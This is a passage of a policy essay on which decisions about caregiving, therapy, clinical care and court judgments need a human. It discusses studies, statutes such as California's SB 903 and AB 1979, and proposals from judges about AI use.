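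A reviewer can also seem attentive because she regularly changes the AI's drafts, even if most of her changes are wrong. The reviewer with 22 seconds a case changes 29 decisions a day, or 2.9%, and 19 of those changes are wrong. Her employer can check for this by slipping drafts known to be wrong and drafts known to be correct into her queue, then counting how many of each she changes. If she catches 20% of the errors but needs to catch 38%, the employer should give her fewer cases or better information, or stop presenting her as a safeguard.

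The other half of the test concerns the person whose case it is.

| The person affected | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Notice | Does she learn that software is involved, and who is responsible, in time to do something about it? |
| A hearing | Can she add facts that the form has no room for, and does someone consider them before the result takes effect? |
| Reasons | Does she get the actual grounds, including what the software recommended and what the official made of it? |
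| An appeal that can succeed | Does a person with the power to change the result look at the case afresh, and do some appeals succeed? |

Answering the last question also requires numbers. If nobody ever wins an appeal, either the original decisions are all correct or the appeals are a formality. To find out which, the organisation can send a random sample of rejected appeals to an outside expert who hasn't seen the original result. Planted errors are no use for this check.

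An agency can pass one half of the test and fail the other. An officer with an hour for the file, long experience and full authority is certainly deciding, but the flood victim has no say if the form has no box for dialysis and nobody talks to her. An agency could also hold a patient, courteous hearing in front of an official who has no power to change the amount. The woman at place 212 in the queue fares badly on both halves. No officer ever opened her file, and she has no decision to appeal against because nobody refused her.

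## Which parts of caregiving need a person?

Suppose the flood victim's father lives with her and has dialysis at a clinic three times a week. Each time, someone has to get him out of bed and into a car. Someone also has to remind him to take his pills. He would like company during the four-hour sessions, and he has been too low to eat much since the flood. A kidney specialist judges how much fluid to remove and when to change his treatment. An official decides how many hours of home help the state will pay for. People call all of this care, but the arguments for having a person do it apply much more to some parts than to others.

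### Tasks and relationships

Parks borrowed the four-phase account of care that Joan Tronto set out in *Moral Boundaries* (1993). The phases help to separate the father's needs.

| Phase | In the father's case | What a machine can do |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a need | Someone sees that his ankles are swollen | Much of it, with scales, sensors and cameras |
| Taking responsibility | Someone makes sure he gets help, and answers for it if he doesn't | Pass on the alert |
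| Giving care | Someone lifts him, washes him or adjusts his treatment | A growing share |
| Responding to how he receives it | He winces, jokes or refuses, and the carer changes what she is doing | Adjust to him, though without caring whether he minds |

Noticing what a patient needs and giving care consist largely of tasks whose results somebody can check. One rough test for such a task is whether it would go just as well if the patient slept through it. A machine could turn him in bed or measure his blood pressure while he slept, but it couldn't keep him company. Taking responsibility for him and responding to him depend on a relationship between two people.

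A single caregiving task can include both work that a machine can do and contact that needs a person. In *Designing Robots for Care*, Aimee van Wynsberghe (2013) uses Tronto's phases of care to analyse lifting. A nurse who lifts a patient also touches him, meets his eye and finds out whether he trusts her. A robot that lifts him on its own removes that contact, while a powered suit worn by the nurse spares her back and preserves it. Because both machines do the same lifting, a rule about "lifting" would miss this difference.

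### Lifting, washing and reminding

The best-known case against robot carers is *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006), by Robert and Linda Sparrow. They objected even to robots that only do chores, because a human cleaner may be one of the few people an older person talks to all day. They also argued that a robot that seems fond of its owner cheers him up by deceiving him, and that falsely believing somebody cares about him is no substitute for being cared about.

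Carers may also lose something if machines take over their work. Vallor argued in *Carebots and Caregivers* (2011) that looking after people teaches carers empathy and shows them that they will one day depend on others. A daughter who leaves all of her father's care to a machine misses those lessons. But if she lifts him eight times a day on four hours' sleep, she may mostly learn to resent him, and Vallor accepts that machines could help carers to keep going.

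The first argument for using machines in caregiving is that there are too few carers. Japan's health ministry estimated in 2024 that by 2040 the country would need about 570,000 more care workers than it had in 2022. Machines can also provide help throughout the night. And some people would rather not have a person there, particularly for intimate tasks, as when a man finds it easier to be washed by a machine than by his daughter.

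In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Lucas, Gratch and colleagues found a similar preference in conversation. Participants talked about themselves to an animated interviewer on a screen. Those who believed a computer was running it were less afraid of disclosing things, and showed more sadness, than those who believed a person was operating it. A carer's inability to judge can therefore be an advantage, at least when the patient is ashamed of something.

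Evidence from Japanese nursing homes is more encouraging than the Sparrows' prediction that robots would reduce human contact. Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2025), in *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, followed homes over time and found that those adopting robots also employed more people and kept them longer. Staff spent more of their effort on tasks involving human touch, and the homes had fewer pressure sores and used restraints less. The link with staffing was strongest for monitoring robots, which alert staff when a resident needs them. The researchers didn't assign robots at random, so well-run homes may simply have been quicker to buy them.

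Robots worked less well in the Japanese care home that the anthropologist James Wright describes in *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023). Staff gave up on a lifting robot within days because wheeling it from room to room took time they would otherwise have spent with residents. Paro, a furry robotic seal, needed supervision. One resident kept trying to remove its fur, and another would not eat or go to bed without it.

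Moyle and colleagues (2017) ran a larger trial with 415 Australian residents with dementia. One group received a working Paro, another received a Paro with its robotic features switched off, and a third had their usual care. Residents looked at and talked to the working seal more, but the three groups did not differ on a standard questionnaire about agitation. Some of what a companion robot offers may come from having something soft to hold.

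Whether the Sparrows prove right depends partly on who gets the time a machine saves. If the father has 30 hours of help a week and a machine takes over eight hours of lifting and reminding, his aide could spend those eight hours talking to him, or the state could cut his help to 22 hours.

### Company, and the effect of a label

Companionship seems the hardest part of care to hand over to AI. *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human Versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants, who described something emotional that had happened to them and received a supportive reply. AI wrote the replies, and the researchers changed only what participants believed about who had written them. Participants who were told that a person had written the replies rated them as more empathetic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. They rated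 a reply lower if they suspected that the supposed human had used AI.

The effect came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and concern. People seem fairly willing to believe that a machine understands them, but much less willing to believe that it shares their feelings or cares about them. They also tended to choose a human when they wanted emotional engagement, and some preferred to wait for a human reply rather than get one from an AI immediately.

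*AI Can Help People Feel Heard, but an AI Label Diminishes This Impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) reports an earlier experiment that separately varied who wrote a message and whether it was labelled as coming from AI or a human. AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but people felt less heard when they thought a message came from AI. Invented scores out of 7 show how both can be true.

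| Who wrote the reply | Labelled "human" | Labelled "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| An AI system | 5.6 | 5.1 |

The "AI" label lowers a reply's score by half a point, whether a person or an AI wrote it. In this example, a service that labels its replies truthfully still scores slightly higher with an AI's reply (5.1) than with a person's (5.0). An AI's reply falsely labelled "human" scores highest.

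These experiments show that the source of a message matters to people apart from its wording, so better wording alone won't remove the effect. People seem to be objecting on principle, though they may instead be prejudiced about quality and assume that anything from a machine is generic. The experiments mostly concern brief exchanges with a stranger, so they don't show that the effect would survive years of familiarity, or that people with an AI companion end up worse off. For the father, the realistic alternative to talking with a chatbot during dialysis may be watching television for four hours.

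Longer use has risks that don't show up in a single message. Fang and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. By the end, those who used it more each day were lonelier, depended on it more and socialized less with other people. Since participants chose how long to use it, loneliness may have caused the heavier use.

California already requires a label of this kind. Under AB 3030, a clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters has to tell them so and explain how to reach a human (Inside Privacy, *California enacts health AI bill and protections for neural data*). Pluribus News reported that the clinic doesn't need the label if a licensed provider has reviewed the message. A hospital can therefore avoid the drop in ratings by having a doctor read each message first, which is a good reason to check how long the doctor spends on it.

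### Therapy

Unlike company, therapy has a result that researchers can measure. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College, on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half were given Therabot for four weeks, and the rest were put on a waiting list. On a 27-point depression scale, scores fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 without it. Symptoms of the other two conditions also improved more with the chatbot. Users knew they were talking to a machine, yet rated their bond with it about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with a human therapist.

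The trial compared Therabot with being on a waiting list, so it is evidence that a chatbot is better than nothing, but it doesn't show how one compares with a therapist. Staff also read the conversations and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply.

Spytska (2025) compared a chatbot called Friend with therapists in a trial of 104 women with anxiety disorders in Ukrainian war zones. Anxiety fell by 45% to 50% among those who saw a therapist three times a week and by 30% to 35% among those who used the chatbot. This is a reason to see a therapist when one is available, but a woman who can't get one would give up a large benefit by going without the chatbot. Both chatbots are much less capable than the AI systems of late 2026.

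In August 2025, Illinois enacted HB 1806, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. The law bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for paperwork, and may use an AI-drafted treatment plan once they have reviewed and approved it. But they may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, detect emotions or communicate therapeutically with clients. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

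Under this rule, a company could not sell a chatbot as therapy in Illinois even if the chatbot outperformed every therapist in the state. The law therefore enforces a principled objection, whatever its supporters' reasons were. But people can still confide in general-purpose chatbots that nobody markets as therapy, so the rule may keep out a product that researchers have tested for treating depression while leaving available others that they haven't tested for it.

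California's legislature passed a bill with the same title, SB 903, in August 2026. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026), has a similar list of things that AI may not do, but allows most of them with "review and approval by a licensed professional." AI could also talk to patients therapeutically without that approval if the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared it for the purpose and it complied with federal privacy law. A chatbot maker could therefore have answered the objection with evidence, which it can't do in Illinois. The bill would also have stopped the licensing board from punishing a therapist whose employer required her to use a tool that broke the rules in ways she couldn't control.

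California's SB 903 would have let software give someone a standard questionnaire and score it, but would have required a professional to decide what the score meant. The bill passed the Assembly 74 to 1 and the Senate 40 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September. He found the restrictions too broad and mentioned the requirement that a professional directly approve routine screening decisions, according to Azra Bihorac's post *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026).

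Newsom's objection has some force. Nearly a third of Californians live where there are too few mental health providers, according to *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, a release from the office of Senator Steve Padilla, the bill's author. If a counsellor in such a place had to approve every screening, some people would wait longer, or she would start approving screenings without properly checking them. But screening also determines who never reaches a therapist, and people the software wrongly turns away are unlikely to know they should complain.

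### Who gets how much care

Arkansas pays for aides who help disabled people live at home. Until 2016, a nurse visited each person and used her judgment to set their hours. Then the state adopted a formula. A nurse still visited and asked questions, but software used about 60 of the answers to put each person in a category, which determined their hours. Colin Lecher described the change in *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (2018). Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had been getting 56 hours a week. The formula gave her 32, a cut of nearly three and a half hours a day.

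The state had a reasonable argument for using a formula, since nurses using their own judgment can give similar people different amounts of help. But the formula also produced errors. It was used to assess the amputee whom an assessor had recorded as having no foot problems. The legal dispute also revealed that the software mishandled cerebral palsy, which Dobbs has, and gave hundreds of people the wrong number of care hours.

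People whose hours were cut could no longer get an explanation, because nurses told them that the computer had done it, according to Kevin De Liban, the legal aid lawyer who represented them. The nurse who knew their circumstances could no longer act on what she knew. In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting De Liban's clients, and said that because of the cuts they had gone without food, stayed in soiled clothes and become more isolated at home. An aide is also company for someone who can't go out alone, but the state counted only the aide's tasks and didn't account for the relationship it was cutting.

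In 2018 a judge ruled that Arkansas had adopted the formula without properly consulting the public. There is no single correct answer to how much help a person with a given disability should get, and the people affected had no proper chance to argue about it before the state built one answer into software. Even with a properly adopted formula, someone would need the power to add hours when the form has missed something.

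California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, bars health insurers from letting software "deny, delay, or modify" treatment on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may make that decision. Software may still approve treatment, so the rule, like the one in *AllotNet*, guards only against wrongful refusals.

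A signature requirement can be easy to satisfy, though. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months using a system that let them sign off in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. Cigna disputed the account. SB 1120 requires the professional to review the patient's own clinical history and circumstances. That could hardly be done in 1.2 seconds, but the law sets no minimum time.

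### Clinical judgment

The objection that AI is worse than doctors at diagnosis was already weakening two years ago. In an experiment by Goh and colleagues (2024), 50 doctors diagnosed written cases, half of them with help from GPT-4. The help made little difference, but GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Written cases don't test examining a patient or taking a history, but today's systems are much stronger than GPT-4.

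Some clinical decisions depend on more than a diagnosis. If the father grows frail, dialysis might give him another year, but he would spend much of it in the clinic or recovering from treatment, and he might prefer fewer months at home. Software can estimate how long he would live with each option, but it can't find the right choice in his records, because the choice depends on what he wants the time for. He may not know that until somebody talks it through with him. A chatbot might do some of that well, but his doctor also has to act on his choice and live with having done so.

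On the day he vetoed SB 903, Newsom signed AB 1979, which nurses' unions had sponsored. The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" whenever AI informs a patient's care. They may not use AI to independently perform any clinical function that legally requires a licence, or to direct unlicensed staff in such work. Without the rule on unlicensed staff, a hospital might replace a nurse with an untrained aide who gives injections by following instructions from software. The law does not cover reminders, record-keeping or other communication that involves no professional judgment.

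The wording of California's AB 1979 is weaker than the journalist Brian Merchant (2026) suggests in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, where he describes the law as keeping licensed workers the decision-makers in clinical settings. In April, the bill required hospitals to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on AI output and that a professional exercised independent judgment when approving a decision, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). The versions in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) show that lawmakers changed "exercises" to "retains the ability to exercise" and later dropped the ban on decisions based solely on AI. In a letter of 24 June, *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026), the California Hospital Association opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it, arguing that clinical AI saves lives when clinicians stay at the forefront.

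A nurse who approves every recommendation without reading it may still be able to decide otherwise, so whether the hospital has complied depends on what counts as a reasonable step. If regulators expect hospitals to give her time, information and freedom from pressure, the duty could have a large effect. The law spells out enforcement through licensing boards, which can discipline doctors or seek an injunction against unlicensed practice. These powers are poorly suited to a duty that falls mainly on hospitals.

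AB 1979 also defines the protected decisions by whether they require a licence, instead of listing what only a person may do. If the legislature stopped requiring a licence for some function, AI could take it over without any change to AB 1979. AB 1979 has no exception for AI that performs better than clinicians.

AB 2575 would have given clinicians more of what they need for real independence, but Newsom vetoed it the same day. The April version, in the California Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026), would have required hospitals to give staff information about the AI they used and tell them they could override it when their judgment or the standard of care called for it. It would also have protected staff from retaliation and made it harder for an AI developer or hospital to escape liability by arguing that a nurse should have overridden the system. National Nurses United (2026),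 the union behind the bill, called that defence scapegoating.

Without these rules, the nurse can be blamed whether she follows the advice or overrides it. If she follows bad advice, the hospital can point out that she kept her independent judgment. If she overrides good advice, her employer may discipline her, and a jury may be as harsh as the participants in Bernstein's experiment. Existing professional duties and liability law still apply and may protect her in some cases.

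Newsom objected that the bill would make the Labor Commissioner, who handles retaliation complaints, rule on clinical standards outside that office's expertise. As Nonalgorithmic points out, his veto message did not discuss the liability provision. The objection has some merit, because deciding whether a hospital wrongly punished a nurse for an override can require deciding whether the override was good nursing. A new bill could have the nursing board judge the override and leave the commissioner to determine whether the hospital punished the nurse for it.

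## Can a machine give judgment in court?

An electrician rewires a café and bills the owner £4,000. The owner won't pay because half the sockets don't work. The electrician says they worked when he left. In the same courthouse, a council asks a judge to take a two-year-old girl from her parents because of their drug use and her father's violence. A machine could in principle decide either case, but the reasons for wanting a human judge apply very differently to each.

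### Vos's position

The most developed official position on AI judges comes from Sir Geoffrey Vos, who as Master of the Rolls headed the civil courts of England and Wales until the autumn of 2026. In a speech in Edinburgh, *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, Vos (2026) predicted that programs will decide many routine cases as reliably as human judges. He expected courts to use them only with the parties' agreement at first, but thought people would agree almost automatically once they saw how much time and money the programs save. In Sydney, in *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, Vos (2026) suggested starting with calculations such as damages for an injury or the value of a shareholder's stake. He also thought people would probably come to accept machines deciding small disputes like the electrician's.

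Vos would not let courts impose a machine's judgment on anyone who hasn't given fully informed consent. If software gets someone's pension wrong, they can challenge it in court, but a court's own decision is their last chance to assert their rights. This is a good argument for human judges at the final stage, but a weaker one for a first hearing, since the loser can often appeal. Vos acknowledged this difficulty in Durham a year earlier. He said in his *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls* (Vos, 2025) that many will ask why a machine shouldn't take the routine decisions if people can still appeal to a human judge.

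In Edinburgh he gave five reasons why humans will remain important to justice:

1. People will still need human judges to make the final appeal decisions about their basic rights.
2. Humans will have to develop legal principles as society changes.
3. Machines decide very quickly, but people take time to understand and accept a decision, and they need other people to help them.
4. Justice depends as much on people's confidence in the system as on the precise outcomes.
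5. Modern life is complicated even for the young, so people will need lawyers to explain it.

The first two reasons require humans to decide some cases, but appeal courts could handle most of those. The third and fifth require someone to explain decisions, which is a job for lawyers more than judges. Machines can do some of the explaining too, and Vos himself says practically everyone now takes a legal problem to a chatbot before consulting a lawyer.

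Public confidence might be a reason to have a human judge even for the electrician, but an example from Vos counts against relying on it. In *Lawyers and Legal Education in the Machine Age*, Vos (2026) recalled the irritable judges of the past, whose erratic decisions probably led to no more appeals than those of their more reliable successors. If people accept bad judges so readily, their confidence is poor evidence that they are getting justice.

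### An independent and impartial tribunal

Vos also has a legal objection. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing "within a reasonable time by an independent and impartial tribunal established by law". He thinks an AI system is probably not such a tribunal, though he sees arguments on both sides.

In Durham he argued that a machine can only mimic independence, because its training dictates its responses. He conceded that upbringing and education shape human judges as well, but he thought the crucial difference was that machines have no emotions and so can't actually show mercy or sympathy. It's hard to see why a tribunal would need emotions to be independent or impartial, since the café owner would have more reason to worry about impartiality if the judge felt sorry for the electrician.

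A better argument for Vos's conclusion rests on how the European Court of Human Rights assesses independence. It looks at how judges are appointed, how long they serve and what protects them from outside pressure. A minister who wants tougher judgments from human judges has to influence hundreds of people, many of whom would object publicly. If the ministry controls the model, an official could make every court tougher overnight by changing the model's instructions. The company that supplies the model could do the same. If that company is being sued, impartiality is also a problem, since a human judge who owned shares in it would normally have to step aside.

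Parliament could deal with much of this by giving the judiciary control of the model, publishing every change to it, and using a different company's model when the supplier is a party to the case. If these safeguards worked, only the objection about emotion would remain, and it matters much more for the two-year-old than for the electrician.

### The same case before judges and models

Researchers have given the same cases to judges and language models. For *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier study. The appeal concerned an officer convicted of assisting war crimes. The earlier study varied whether he was a Croat who regretted the violence or a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal, and whether the precedent supported upholding or overturning his conviction.

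When the precedent supported conviction, the judges upheld the conviction for all the unrepentant defendants but only 40% of the remorseful ones. GPT-4o upheld it in 96% and 100% of runs. The judges' percentages are very imprecise because 31 judges were spread over four versions of the case. Remorse might also conceivably be relevant to what the officer had intended. Still, the model followed the precedent much more closely than the judges did. Law students in a similar experiment behaved more like the model than like the judges.

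A second experiment used a more ordinary case. A woman suffered injuries worth $750,000 in a car accident, and the judge had to choose between the laws of two states. Kansas limited this kind of compensation to $250,000, while Nebraska had no limit. Some judges had to apply Wyoming's rule, which selects the law of the state where the accident happened. Others had to apply South Dakota's looser standard, which selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The researchers took this to be the state where both parties lived.

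In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) report that 61 federal judges followed the law 52% of the time, while GPT-5 followed it in all 200 runs. In this study, neither the judges nor the model favoured the more sympathetic party. But the judges seem to have disliked the limit on compensation, since they applied it in 31% of their cases when the law required it in 46%. They departed from the law more often under the loose standard than under the firm rule.

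The result is somewhat less bad for the judges than it looks. Posner and Saran acknowledge that South Dakota's standard may leave room for a different answer, so some of the judges' "errors" may have been legitimate uses of discretion. Also, the model's 200 runs were repeated attempts at eight versions of one case, which is much less evidence than 200 different cases would be.

Even where the judges did depart from the law, some people will think they were right, because the limit would have left a badly injured woman with a third of her damages. But judges can object to a law more openly. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down limits of this kind as unconstitutional, giving reasons that lawyers can criticise and legislators can answer. A judge who quietly picks the other state's law gives nobody that opportunity. A court that reliably follows the law is better for the electrician,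 who wants to know before he sues whether he is likely to win.

Eric Posner himself remains sceptical about AI judges. In a lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he questioned whether a model's stated reasons are what produced its decision. But none of the human judges in the war crimes experiment mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, although it apparently affected their decisions. Posner also objected that human judges belong to a complex institution that would be hard to replicate, and that models learn the law's "official story" from published opinions, which leave out much of what influences judges. He said he wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it" when a case could go either way.

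Models have also done badly at legal work. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested several models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. They averaged 72% for factual correctness but less than 40% for legal reasoning. One examiner said of a model's work that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". In another 2025 test, which Posner and Saran cite, some older models contradicted themselves on up to half of the questions when asked them again. Posner and Saran found the best results among the newest reasoning models, and Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's perfect score. The systems of late 2026 are stronger still, so the Polish results are a poor guide to what machines can do now. But they still point to a problem with review, because a bad judgment that reads well is easy to approve.

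### Would people accept an AI judge?

Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, wants a stricter limit on AI than Vos does. He accepts that AI can help judges manage large amounts of material but thinks it should never replace them, according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* (2026). A judge needs to empathise with people's "aspirations, their failings and their follies", he wrote, and "impression as well as moral and emotional response are important". He doesn't appear to make an exception for people who would choose a machine judge.

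In the war crimes experiment, the judges' emotional response may have helped the remorseful officer, but if so, it also hurt the one who had mocked the tribunal. The judges had to decide whether he was guilty under the law, not whether he was likeable. Emotion is more legitimate where the law requires a moral judgment, as it often does in sentencing. Sumption's argument therefore applies much better to some decisions than to others, even within a single criminal case.

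He also predicts that people will accept an adverse decision less readily from a machine than from a human. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia tested a closely related claim in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022) by asking members of the public to rate the fairness of proceedings before human and AI judges. Participants considered the human judges fairer, but the gap shrank when the AI judge gave people a hearing or made its decision easier to interpret. An AI judge that held a hearing could seem as fair as a human judge who didn't.

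Participants seemed to prefer human judges mostly because they believed humans would be more accurate and thorough. Doubts about whether the judge would understand the person's point of view mattered less, so their objection appears to be mainly about performance. However, the participants were reading about other people's cases. Someone who has just lost her daughter may react differently from someone imagining it, and no experiment of this kind can reproduce that reaction.

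If a hearing matters so much, a court shouldn't automate the electrician's claim by giving him a form with six boxes. A language model could ask both men what happened, request photographs and put each side's account to the other. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) accepts that AI might manage repetitive small claims, and considers the possibility of appeal to a human judge an important safeguard. It also warns that a party who knows how to use AI could gain an unfair advantage over one who doesn't. A café chain could test 500 versions of its defence on a similar model before choosing which to submit, which it couldn't do with a human judge.

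### Is consent free when the court takes two years?

People already agree to some forms of machine judgment outside the courts. In Sydney, Vos said eBay decides 60 million disputes a year, within 24 hours, and resolves 90% of them without human intervention. He also described a more cautious scheme. In December 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a private body that supplies arbitrators, announced an AI arbitrator for small two-party construction disputes that can be settled on documents alone. Software evaluates the claims and drafts the award, and a human arbitrator reviews the reasoning. Vos sees no objection in principle if competent commercial parties agree to this.

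Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) go much further in *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, which promotes their own product, Arbitrus. They say it performs as well as human arbitrators and cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to a flat $10,000, and they expect private systems like it to outcompete public courts. These figures come from people selling the product, and even $10,000 is more than the electrician is owed. The access argument is strongest for people like him, who can't afford any lawyer or arbitrator, and a cheap public service would help them more than a private one at that price.

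Suppose the public court offers him a choice. A human judge can hear his claim in two years, the delay Vos imagined for an injury claim, or a machine can decide it this afternoon. He has wages to pay, so he chooses the machine. Article 6 entitles him to both a hearing within a reasonable time and an independent tribunal. If Vos is right that a machine isn't an independent tribunal, the state is making him give up one part of his right to get the other. An extra option doesn't normally force anyone to take it, and without the machine he would still have to wait, but the state is responsible for that wait as well as for the offer.

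But if the café owner expects to lose, he can refuse to let the machine decide and keep the £4,000 for two more years. Requiring both sides to consent therefore gives a debtor a way to delay, and the electrician may never get the quick decision he was willing to accept.

How freely people can choose between a judge and the machine also depends on what the state does with its judges. Suppose a court receives and decides 900 small claims a month and has a backlog of 21,600, so each claim takes 24 months. If both parties in a third of new claims agree to use the machine, the judges receive 600 claims a month, still decide 900, and reduce the backlog by 300 a month. After three years the backlog is 10,800 and the wait is 12 months.

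But the finance ministry may notice that a third of the work has gone and cut a third of the judges. The court now receives 600 claims a month and decides 600, so the backlog stays at 21,600, which takes 36 months to work through. People who insist on a human judge now wait a year longer than they did before the court had the machine, so more of them will choose the machine just to avoid the wait.

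Consent would therefore mean more if the state guaranteed a human hearing within, say, six months. Courts should also accept consent only if people give it after a dispute has started. Otherwise every phone contract and tenancy agreement could include a line accepting machine judgment, and hardly anyone would read it.

Alternatively, the machine could decide first, without asking for consent, and either side would have the right to a fresh hearing before a human judge. The owner would have to pay the £4,000 to the court while he waited, so he would gain nothing by stalling. This would break Vos's rule, but people could still get a human decision if they wanted one. It would work badly for anyone too ill, frightened or busy to ask for the second hearing. That risk may be acceptable for a £4,000 invoice, particularly since many people in that position never sue.

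### When a judge uses AI

Vos says he finds it hardest to draw the line between a machine-made judgment and a machine-assisted one. The programs that lawyers use for research can also answer the question the judge has to decide, and they do it much faster than anyone can check their answers. He thinks a judge given 1,000 recommendations will end up approving them, for the same reasons as any other overloaded reviewer.

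England's judiciary has tried to prevent this with a strict rule. On 9 October 2026, Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI and Vos's successor, issued the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which allows AI to "support but not replace judicial decision-making". The responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, as Rose (2026) reports in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*. Pilots have used AI for tasks such as transcription, summaries and chronologies.

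Even a summary written by a machine can determine the outcome of a case. Suppose the council's file on the two-year-old runs to 900 pages and software reduces it to a ten-page chronology. The chronology includes every police visit but omits the three weeks when the mother took the girl to her sister's house to get away from the father. The judge reads the chronology, thinks hard and writes every word of the judgment herself. Officially, the software only helped with administration. But to check the summary properly, she would have to read all 900 pages, which the software was meant to make unnecessary.

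Some countries have written rules that reserve judging to judges:

- **Italy.** Its AI law of September 2025 reserves to the judge every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and adopting measures. This covers several stages of the decision, but leaves open whether writing a chronology counts as assessing the facts.
- **India.** The Supreme Court published draft regulations for consultation in June 2026, at a time when Indian courts had more than 56 million pending cases. rawveg (2026) reports in *Fifty-Seven Million Cases* that the draft would ban AI from adjudicating or sentencing, and from scoring bail eligibility, the risk of reoffending or a witness's credibility. It would permit transcription, translation and legal research.
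- **China.** Courts there use AI in sentencing but, as Vos notes, keep a human in the loop. In 2022 the Supreme People's Court said that AI may not replace judges' decisions however far the technology advances.

The Chinese rule is as clear a principled objection as any court has adopted, but it prohibits less than India's draft would. A Chinese judge may still receive a machine's recommended sentence. India's draft would stop judges from seeing a bail score at all, so there would be no question of whether they would really depart from it. However, they would also lose any good advice such a score could give.

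AI can help courts resolve more cases without deciding them. In *Courts of Tomorrow* (2026), Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to three groups. The first received an AI assistant called JudgeGPT and training specific to it, the second received the assistant and general training on technology and law, and the third received only the general training. Districts with more judges in the first group resolved more cases. For a district with a typical share of such judges, the gain was about 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. Appeal rates fell slightly, although Vos's irritable judges are a reason not to rely too heavily on appeals as a measure of quality.

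The training seems to have mattered a lot. Judges who received it used the assistant about four times as much as those with general training. They used it more for improving and summarising text and less for open-ended legal questions, where mistakes are harder to spot. But with a 6.3% gain, the court with the two-year wait would decide only about 57 more claims a month and would need roughly 15 years to halve the delay. Training more of the judges might speed this up, but a country with a very long queue will probably still be tempted to let machines decide.

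Judges must also still be able to disagree with the software. Hilborne (2026) reports in *Sales* that Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, thinks AI may lead to a smaller and better-trained "expert cadre" of lawyers and judges who supervise it. He suggests training future lawyers without AI so that they can supervise it. But each member of a smaller group would have more decisions to supervise, and the training would be wasted if they had no time to use it.

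Courts could also ask the software for the best argument for each side, with page references, instead of a recommendation. Vos mentioned in Durham that machines can give equally compelling reasons for opposite decisions. That is alarming if the machine decides the case, but useful if it assists a judge, who would then have to choose between the arguments rather than just approve the software's answer.

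### The invoice and the child

| Possible reason for a human judge | The invoice | The child |
|---|---|---|
| The law leaves the answer open | Mostly not. The wiring met the contract or it didn't. | Yes. Someone has to decide how much risk justifies breaking up a family. |
| Mercy or empathy has a proper role | Hardly. Mercy for the owner would be at the electrician's expense. | Some, though sympathy for the parents could endanger the girl. |
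| Someone must answer for the result | The court service can correct an error and pay for it. | The parents, and later the girl, may want to know who decided and why. |
| A mistake is hard to undo | No. The court can order repayment with interest. | Yes. She may settle with another family, and adoption is very hard to reverse. |
| Consent can't justify using a machine | It can, if the human court is a real alternative. | The girl can't consent, and her parents may fear that refusing will count against them. |

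Almost nothing in the invoice case requires a human judge, as long as the machine is accurate, holds a proper hearing and lets the loser reach a person. If the owner accused the electrician of deliberately cutting the wires, the electrician would have a much stronger claim to have another person judge him, because a finding of fraud could end his career.

Nearly every reason for having a human judge applies to the child's case, including role reversal, since the judge may have children whom the state could also remove. It would also be hard to prove that a machine would decide the case better. If the court removes the girl, no one will find out how she would have done at home, just as researchers cannot find out what jailed defendants would have done if released.

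Vos has become less certain about family cases. He once said that people would never accept machines making such emotional decisions, but in Durham he acknowledged that some might prefer a machine because it takes the emotion out of a custody dispute. He also suggested that in cases about children, whether society accepts and empathises with the answer may matter more than whether it is right. That can't be the main test for the girl. If her father is going to injure her, a decision that everyone sympathised with won't help her. If a machine proved much better at recognising that danger, a judge ought to hear its assessment and would need very good reasons to ignore it.

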